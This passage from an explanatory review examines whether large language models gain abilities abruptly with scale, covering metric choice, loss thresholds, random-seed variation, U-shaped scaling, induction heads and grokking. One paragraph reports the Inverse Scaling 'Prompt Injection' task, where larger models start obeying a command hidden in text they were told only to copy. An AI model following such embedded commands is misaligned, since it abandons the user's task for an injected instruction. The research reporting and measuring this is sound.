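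The most direct test in this part of the paper used LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had made available. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and they say that one of them, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, showed no jump under the original metric either, though Wei's list counts it as emergent in LaMDA.

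Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may appear by chance because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to apply.

### How well does the emergence score work?

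The numerical score in the BIG-Bench analysis is the benchmark's own measure of breakthroughness, which Schaeffer and colleagues renamed the emergence score. It is the range of the results divided by the root median square of the steps between consecutive results.

Berti and colleagues consider the analysis too strict. Their example is four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the root median square is 10. Dividing the range, 85, by 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but 8.5 is far below 100, the cutoff that Berti and colleagues attribute to the paper. They suggest that a score between 20 and 100 might also qualify, though their own example scores below 20.

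The paper does not state a cutoff of 100, or any other threshold, in its main text or appendices. Its chart of BIG-Bench results only plots the scores on an axis from 0 to 600. King's reading group could not work out how the researchers had chosen a cutoff. This is a gap in the analysis, because the count of "at most 5" metrics depends on the cutoff.

No cutoff would fix the score's main weakness, which is that it depends heavily on tiny changes among the small models.

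| Results of four models of increasing size | Root median square of the steps | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90% | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 2% | 0.01 | 200 |
| 0, 0, 0, 60% | 0 | undefined |

In the second row, the largest model fails 98 out of 100 questions, yet the score is more than twenty times that of the first row. The third row is the standard picture of an emergent ability, but it has no score because the formula would involve dividing by zero.

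Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that a high emergence score only suggests emergence, so they also used Wei's list, which does not depend on the score's formula or on any cutoff. Their count from the list was similar, at 4 metrics instead of 5. The score's defects therefore do not overturn the finding that reported jumps appear mostly under a few metrics.

### Producing jumps in image networks

If a harsh metric can make gradual progress look sudden, it should do so even in a field where nobody has reported sudden jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no such jumps in networks that process images, so they tried to create the appearance of them by using harsh metrics.

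They began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained autoencoders of various sizes on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the score rose abruptly at a particular network size.

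The other two experiments imitated exact match more closely. Transformers learned to classify handwritten characters, and a simpler network learned to classify handwritten digits. In both, accuracy on single images rose steadily with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. For the digits, the effect was especially strong when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes.

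Miranda called this an intervention in the AIhub interview, because the researchers changed only the metric and a jump appeared. The experiments show that a metric can be enough to produce a jump, but they can't establish that metrics produced the jumps in language models. The researchers had also deliberately looked for cutoffs that would give the right shape.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues claimed

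Public accounts often overstated the result. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, Rylan Schaeffer said that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The article concluded that there was no need to worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, but no experiment in the paper tested anything close to that.

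The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the version published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, called it only "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

Their central claim is that the same outputs from a given model family on a given task can show a jump or not, depending on the metric a researcher chooses. They demonstrated this for two GPT-3 arithmetic tasks and a few LaMDA tasks. They could not rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were closed to outsiders, so for those families they relied on the pattern of published results.

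They did not claim to show how to predict a jump. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considered it an open question whether smooth metrics from small models could be used to predict a large model's exact-match score.

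They also stated explicitly that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and they allowed that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes much the same position. It accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have since found sharp transitions in continuous metrics too.

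## Which jumps remain under a continuous metric?

Loss and the Brier score are continuous metrics, which change gradually with the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. A jump in such a metric therefore means that those probabilities changed quickly from one model size to the next.

Van Duijn and colleagues write in their textbook that loss and token probability follow a smooth, predictable curve even where accuracy jumps. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, thought this account was incomplete. He said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that jumps also occur under continuous metrics and on single-step tasks.

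### Wei's reply to the critics

Jason Wei answered the metric argument in 2023. He first argued that people often need an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thought any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little help in testing whether the model can add. This is a good reason to score by exact match, but it doesn't show that the models changed suddenly, since a score can matter to users and still make a gradual change look sudden.

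Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it predicted a large model's exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He wrote that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half the compute.

His strongest evidence was that loss itself does not always fall smoothly. In one BIG-Bench task, a model has to transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which linguists use to write sounds. LaMDA's loss on this task fell slowly among the smaller models, then bent sharply downwards at about the size where its ordinary score began to rise. Wei and colleagues had reported a similar "elbow" in 2022 for two other tasks with written answers, modified arithmetic and unscrambling words. The p^L formula can't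 explain a bend in the loss, because it assumes that loss falls smoothly. The evidence comes from one model family, though, and the small models were already improving before the bend.

Wei also considered the objection that any jump would turn into a slope if researchers trained models of enough intermediate sizes. He accepted this in theory, since nobody expects one extra parameter to turn a model that guesses into one that is right 90 percent of the time. But he found it notable that performance stays flat up to some size and then starts to rise, so the rise can't be predicted from the flat part.

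### Tasks in which every step must succeed

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in "Emergent abilities and grokking", a 2023 post on the blog *Windows on Theory*. He compared a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to near certainty. The sudden change disappears if we measure height instead, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

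Barak argued that many real tasks are nevertheless like the hurdle, because one mistake can ruin a long piece of reasoning. If each step of a 50-step solution has a 90 percent chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole solution succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. The critics used the same arithmetic to explain jumps away, but here the multiplication is part of the task and not just a scoring choice.

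He added that researchers can build a smooth score for a complex task only if they know how to divide it into simpler parts, and they often don't know how until someone has solved the task. They might therefore forecast a model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

Barak's own research gives a small example, in which he and his colleagues trained networks to decide whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Both measures of the networks' answers, the error rate and the loss, dropped abruptly during training, although the weights on the relevant positions had been changing more gradually.

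### A tipping point in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss, which is the loss on the text used for training, instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. They then plotted the checkpoints' scores on 12 benchmarks against their loss. Checkpoints of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model and a large one with equal loss scored about the same.

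On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then the scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, the math problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on these four.

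To check whether the tipping point appeared only because they had measured accuracy, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One of these, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose, as accuracy had.

The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the four options, so lower is better. This score improved before the tipping point, but it can improve without a model getting any better at picking the correct option. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, while a model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and their models did better than that only after the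 loss had passed the tipping point.

The same point may weaken an earlier result by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they rescored it with the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because one score for the smallest model would otherwise be implausibly low. If they are right, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, and the smooth curve among the smaller models shows them only approaching the level of guessing. Du and colleagues inferred the division from the published chart and did not confirm it.

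Loss on the correct option can mislead in a similar way. A model that has merely learned to answer with A, B, C or D gives more probability to all four letters, so its loss on the correct one falls. Wei and colleagues saw the losses on right and wrong options fall together in LaMDA and separate only at the scale where accuracy rose. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and others later found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because of the probability that models give to wrong options. For multiple-choice questions, a useful continuous metric has to compare the right option with the wrong ones.

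Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, by which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. In their formula, performance relative to chance depends on the loss L and a threshold η:

performance = f(L) if L is below η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is about 2.2, and f(L) increases as the loss falls. The formula doesn't require f to be steep. Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat until the loss reaches the threshold, and they describe the climb after that as gradual. This is good evidence that an ability can be absent at first and that early results don't indicate it will appear, but much weaker evidence that it appears suddenly.

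The tipping point of 2.2 also applies only to the researchers' own models. Loss depends on the training text and the vocabulary, so another developer's model with a loss of 2.2 might be better or worse. The researchers found the same general relation between loss and performance in two other model families, Pythia and LLaMA, but could not check for the tipping point in either. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released its checkpoints.

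### Why one training run jumps and another improves steadily

Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its training data.

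The researchers trained models on two tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds long numbers and writes the digits of the answer in reverse order. The training examples had counts of up to 30 numbers and additions of up to 35 digits, while the tests used counts of 60 numbers and additions of 40 digits. A model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that still worked on longer problems. The researchers trained each model size with 250 different random seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

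At many sizes, some runs solved most of the longer problems, others solved almost none, and few fell in between. As the networks grew, a larger share of runs succeeded, and the scores of successful runs rose.

This is enough to make one series of models jump while another improves steadily. For example, suppose failing runs always score 5 percent and someone trains two series, A and B, each with one model per size.

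| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Score in series A | Score in series B | Average of all possible runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 5% | 70% | 18% |
| Medium | 40% | 5% | 80% | 35% |
| Large | 60% | 90% | 90% | 56% |
| Very large | 80% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

Series A had two failures followed by two successes, so its score jumps from 5 to 90 percent. Every run in series B succeeded, so its score rises gently. You couldn't tell from either series that the chance of success was increasing by the same amount at each step. Zhao and colleagues found real examples of both patterns in the counting task, where seed 93 gave the most sudden improvement and seed 205 the steadiest. Neither seed was special, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each new size is in effect another random draw.

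In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The full distribution of scores still showed one abrupt change, between two and three layers. Two-layer networks hardly ever learned to add longer numbers, but some three-layer networks were highly successful. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in larger networks, so someone who trained a single model of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

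### Do the two clusters depend on the metric?

Zhao and colleagues had used exact match, so the gap between success and failure might have come from the scoring. They therefore calculated a continuous score, the worst-token loss, which is the largest loss on any token of a problem's correct answer, averaged over all test problems. They computed each token's loss given the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake could not cause others.

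The runs still formed two clusters, more clearly in addition than in counting. One could object that worst-token loss is nearly as harsh as exact match, because a single bad token determines the whole answer's score. Zhao and colleagues chose it because errors were rare and an average over all tokens would have hidden them. Their experiment with larger language models used ordinary loss, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

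For that experiment they used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training such models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model, though an appendix lists only 20 runs per mixture for the larger one.

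| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

With 10 percent MMLU questions in its training data, the larger model reached at least about 25 percent in every run. Greater size and more relevant data therefore both made success more likely.

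The loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters. Zhao and colleagues tested whether these could be due to chance using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model trained on 10 percent MMLU questions, the test gave p < 0.001, meaning that a departure that large would occur in fewer than one experiment in a thousand if the true distribution had only one peak. There were also clusters in the loss of poor models that were not visible in their accuracy. But loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so the seeds did not divide the models into generally good and generally bad ones.

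The main difference between the clusters in these MMLU results was whether a model had learned the multiple-choice format, which makes the results weaker evidence about knowledge than they might seem. Guessing gives 25 percent, so a model that scores near zero is failing to produce valid answers. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, however, the models already scored 25 percent before the threshold, and a reading test with a similar format showed no such threshold. The two teams seem to have measured different changes on the same benchmark.

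The more serious limitation is that the Qwen models were only partly reinitialised and kept most of what they had learned in their original training. The experiment therefore measures how often a damaged model regains an ability rather than how often a new one acquires it. Even the larger model was far smaller than those in the 2022 survey.

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on a grammar task, using 80 random seeds for each setup. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, here "does", to the front. A simpler but wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently. These clusters of scores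 also appeared in the loss, a continuous metric.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines checkpoints of existing Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random initialisations for each size. It confirms that some abilities appear sharply and at random during training, and links their appearance to the learning of particular attention patterns. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with dozens of seeds for models of 100 billion parameters, so it remains unknown how much of the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM came from luck.

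### When easy and hard questions cancel out

An average can also stay flat because different questions change in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on MMLU and other multiple-choice tasks. They used a continuous score based on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. Under this score, performance on MMLU and an arithmetic task still rose sharply after a threshold, but performance rose smoothly on a set of questions in Persian.

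They then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the easiest questions, performance improved with training compute, got worse, and then improved again. On the hardest, it got worse and then improved. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out. For example, if the score on easy questions falls from 60 to 50 while the score on hard ones rises from 10 to 20, the average stays at 35. The average began to climb at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly where performance on the easy questions started improving again.

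One of the easy questions is which of four foods comes from cacao seeds. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 37 percent, the 160-million model 71 percent, and the 1-billion model only 32 percent. One of the hard questions is in which direction heat doesn't flow. Wu and Lo suggest that small models overlooked the "doesn't", because on average they gave 29 percent to the option that would be right without it and only 18 percent to the correct one. But they also gave 29 percent to another wrong option, so the example only partly fits this explanation.

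Their grouping is also flawed, because they rated a question as hard if the models below the threshold did badly on it, then measured the same models on those questions. Some difference between the groups would appear even if the models answered at random. A better test would sort the questions with one set of models and measure the trends with another. Still, they did not find the opposing trends on three tasks where performance had improved steadily, and this gives their explanation some support.

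Which jumps remained also depended on the choice of continuous metric. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share of the total probability across the options, the sharp rise on arithmetic disappeared, but the one on MMLU remained. They preferred the share because it followed accuracy more closely.

### Performance that falls and then rises

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, then improves greatly at a still larger size. Researchers call this U-shaped scaling. Many of the examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 entries.

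In one winner, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. In the solved examples in the prompt, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that judges by the outcome gets it wrong.

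*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The models' accuracies on Hindsight Neglect were as follows:

| PaLM parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

Someone who had seen only the first two models' results would have expected the larger models to do even worse. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's performance on the same task, and Wei cites both sets of results as some of the best evidence for emergence. As PaLM grew, its performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, declined throughout on four and improved throughout on one.

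Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task". In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier one, here judging the bet by its outcome, and therefore score below chance. Large models ignore the distractor and do the real task. The team called this explanation speculative and did not test it. The dip disappeared when the prompt had one additional example that included the reasoning, with the four models scoring 54.9, 56.5, 90.8 and 97.1 percent.

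Wei doubted that another metric could make the original curve smooth. The p^L formula can't produce that curve from steadily improving models, because p^L rises whenever p rises. But accuracy may exaggerate the swings. On another winning task, which tests a simple logical inference, PaLM's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0 and then rose to 76. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a slight change in the model's preference between "yes" and "no" could change the score on the whole test.

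Performance on one task, Prompt Injection, reverses under a continuous metric. The model must copy or capitalize a sentence without obeying a command inside it, and the score is the loss on the correct continuation. McKenzie and colleagues found that the loss fell until about 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute and then rose, as larger models began to follow the command. The early trend was as misleading about larger models as it is in U-shaped scaling, where performance declines before it improves.

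Random variation between runs can also produce a U-shaped curve. In the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider, because the share of runs that succeeded fell temporarily. Among the successful runs alone, accuracy rose throughout.

### Which parts of the 2022 definition hold up?

Wei and colleagues had combined absence in small models, a sharp rise and failed extrapolation. The later results support these to different degrees.

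| Result | Absent in smaller models? | Sharp rise? | Does extrapolation fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on phonetic transliteration (Wei and colleagues) | No, loss was already falling | Yes, a clear bend | Yes |
| MMLU and C-Eval plotted against loss (Du and colleagues) | Yes, at chance level | Weak support, since the climb was gradual | Yes |
| Counting and addition (Zhao and colleagues) | Only below a minimum size | Yes, in some single runs | Yes for single runs, much less for the average |
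| MMLU in 56 models (Wu and Lo) | Yes on average, but not on every question | Yes | Yes for the average score |
| Hindsight Neglect (Wei, Kim and colleagues) | Yes, at or below chance | Yes, but only measured by accuracy | Yes, even the direction was wrong |

The claim that extrapolation fails has the broadest support. The evidence for a sharp rise is weaker, because a jump between two models may reflect random variation between training runs. MMLU comes closest to meeting all three conditions, since two teams using different models and different continuous scores both found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

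## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

An ability can appear suddenly between one checkpoint and the next in a single training run, or between a smaller finished model and a larger one in the same family. The 2022 reports were mostly about finished models. Researchers who look inside networks mostly study single runs, because they can compare the same network just before and just after a jump.

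A sudden change during training can produce a jump in ability between model sizes. Suppose a developer trains three models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. If an ability appears after 200 billion tokens in the largest model but would take 350 billion in the medium one and 500 billion in the smallest, only the largest finished model has it, though the others would gain it with longer training. If the ability instead appears after 5 billion tokens in all three, every finished model has it, and comparing them would reveal no jump, however suddenly the ability appeared during training.

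### Attention heads and induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every position in a text, a head gives each token up to that point a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The grid of weights for a whole text is the head's attention pattern.

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses that record to locate "sat" and raises its probability. A standard transformer with one layer can't do this, because its heads receive only the tokens themselves,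 and nothing in the word "sat" shows what came before it. The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. They measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses what it has already read. This gap started below 0.15, grew to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed the same for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed while the gap was growing, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

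The gap ended at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes, except those with one layer, where it never grew much. It therefore jumped during training but hardly changed with model size. The jump may have come at similar times partly because nearly all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the network design so that a single head could use information about a token and the one before it. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models built only of attention layers eliminated almost all of the gap. They did not run this removal test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models is mostly that the induction heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

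### Transplanting attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, connects the two kinds of suddenness through experiments on the Pythia models. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each training run, and Baherwani's team studied ten runs at each of five model sizes.

In their repetition task, the prompt contains a string that starts with 1 and ends with 9, followed by the same string without its last token. A model has the ability if it assigns the highest probability to 9 as the next token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The time of learning varied greatly between seeds, but larger models learned earlier on average. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, so if models of a given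 size usually learn late, more of their runs will end without the ability.

The probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart for most of training, so the rise took less than 1 percent of the run, though it may have been gradual within that interval.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern on the prompt in the first checkpoint that solved the task. They then gave the same prompt to the preceding checkpoint, which could not solve the task, and replaced one head's pattern at a time with its pattern from the later checkpoint, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Transplanting the patterns of the top 16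 heads together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the missing ability.

Two of these heads had previously spread their attention almost evenly. In the later checkpoint, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy, much as in an induction head, and the model needed both heads. The rest of the earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens.

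The transplant also worked on three other tasks. In the first, the model must complete a word whose beginning and end appeared earlier in the text, and in the second, it must continue a numbered list. In the third, it reads about Mary and John and must name the person John gives something to. At the final position, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

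The researchers selected and tested the heads on the same prompt, so each result applies most directly to that prompt. In the largest model, pairs of repetition prompts shared on average 6 of their 16 most important heads, while random selection would give one or two. Other prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times, so a benchmark that averages many prompts should improve less abruptly than the probability on any one of them.

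### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task where it is known. A small transformer reads 16 random bits and must write 16 more, following a rule that mathematicians call a linear map. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, if a new bit depends on positions 2, 7 and 11, and these contain 1, 0 and 1, the new bit is 0. The positions stay fixed throughout training, but the model has to learn them.

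The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in stages, as the model learned the rule for one output bit after another. During one drop, which took about 500 training steps, two attention heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending, between them, to the correct positions for a single bit. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct positions from the start, the flat periods disappeared. With eight relevant bits instead of three, a model without this bias made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with it the model learned the task in fewer than 1,000.

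Transformers learned every version with 8 input bits. With 16 bits, they struggled when about half of the bits mattered. With 32, they nearly always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on only one bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns may explain this, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

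Longer texts also make patterns harder to learn. In a second artificial task, each symbol depended on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. The flat period grew with row length, and at 512 symbols per row no model made progress in 10,000 steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for induction heads in a simplified transformer. The time an induction head took to form grew with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

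Larger models usually have more attention heads, and adding heads helped on both of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks. At a fixed network width, even a model with 128 tiny heads quickly learned the first task, a linear map, but the second task required heads with more capacity. A one-layer model reliably solved the linear map, while models with 8 or 12 layers had not solved it after 10,000 steps. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine how quickly a network learns a pattern. The researchers suggest that more heads help because each searches separately, which improves the chance that one will find the right pattern.

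### Hidden progress on parity

The linear map is a set of parity problems, the odd-or-even tasks in Barak's blog post. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports the original experiments. In one, a network reads 50 random bits and must decide whether 3 particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. There are 19,600 possible sets of three.

On this task, a network that has found two of the three positions still does no better than guessing, getting half the answers right, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy and loss stay flat because of the task itself, and no other way of scoring the answers would reveal partial success.

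Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the network tries sets at random until it finds the right one. Random search would make some runs succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on the random choice of training examples.

Their mathematical analysis suggests instead that training, averaged over many examples, adjusts the weights for the relevant positions slightly differently from the others. Each step adds to this difference until the relevant weights are large enough to affect the answers. For a simplified network, the researchers proved that the error rate stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all the time before success. They could still see progress by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

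Wider parity networks learned faster only up to a point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra attention heads help by searching separately, because adding more separate searches should keep helping. But most of the parity networks were not transformers, so extra heads may help transformers for some other reason.

### Grokking

A network can also memorize its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave its name to cases where performance on new examples rises from chance to nearly perfect well after performance on the training examples has peaked.

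The most detailed explanation comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and trained the network repeatedly on 30 percent of them. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it learned to solve nearly all of them.

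By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network had learned to add angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network computes a score for each possible answer c to the sum a + b:

score(c) ≈ weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, the five cosines partly cancel out, so its score is lower.

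Nanda and colleagues could then measure the two methods separately at every stage of training. They calculated the loss using only the part of the output that came from these five frequencies, and again with that part removed. Training had three phases:

| Passes through the data | What changes inside the network | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training sums | Poor |
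| 1,400 to 9,400 | The angle method gradually replaces memorized answers | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remains of memorization disappear | Rises suddenly to near perfect |

So the network had largely learned the rule before its performance on new sums improved. Without weight decay (a training rule that continually shrinks the weights) or a similar pressure, the network never learned to solve new sums. Weight decay favours the angle method because that method needs smaller weights than memorization. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases for other mathematical operations.

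These measurements explain a jump but don't predict it. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to discover which five frequencies mattered, and they had no way to tell in advance when the sudden improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually develop such measures by analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to earlier checkpoints.

Grokking is probably a poor model for most jumps in language models. It requires a network to train on the same small set of examples many times, while language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. Grokking also depends on how the network is trained. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks where it normally occurs. The parity experiments support the more general lesson that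 a network can make steady progress without its answers improving.

### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

If a model learns its abilities in jumps, the smooth fall in its overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. The share of tokens that require the k-th quantum follows a power law:

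p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1), with α above zero

Suppose the loss is b on tokens whose quantum the model lacks and a on all others. The average loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta is then approximately

L ≈ a + constant × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the formula becomes a scaling law.

For example, suppose α is 1, so the second skill is used a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. Suppose also that each skill requires a million parameters and reduces the loss from 4 to 1 on the tokens that need it.

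| Parameters | Skills learned | Loss on tokens that need skill 50 | Average loss above the minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 4 | 1.18 |
| 10 million | 10 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0018 |

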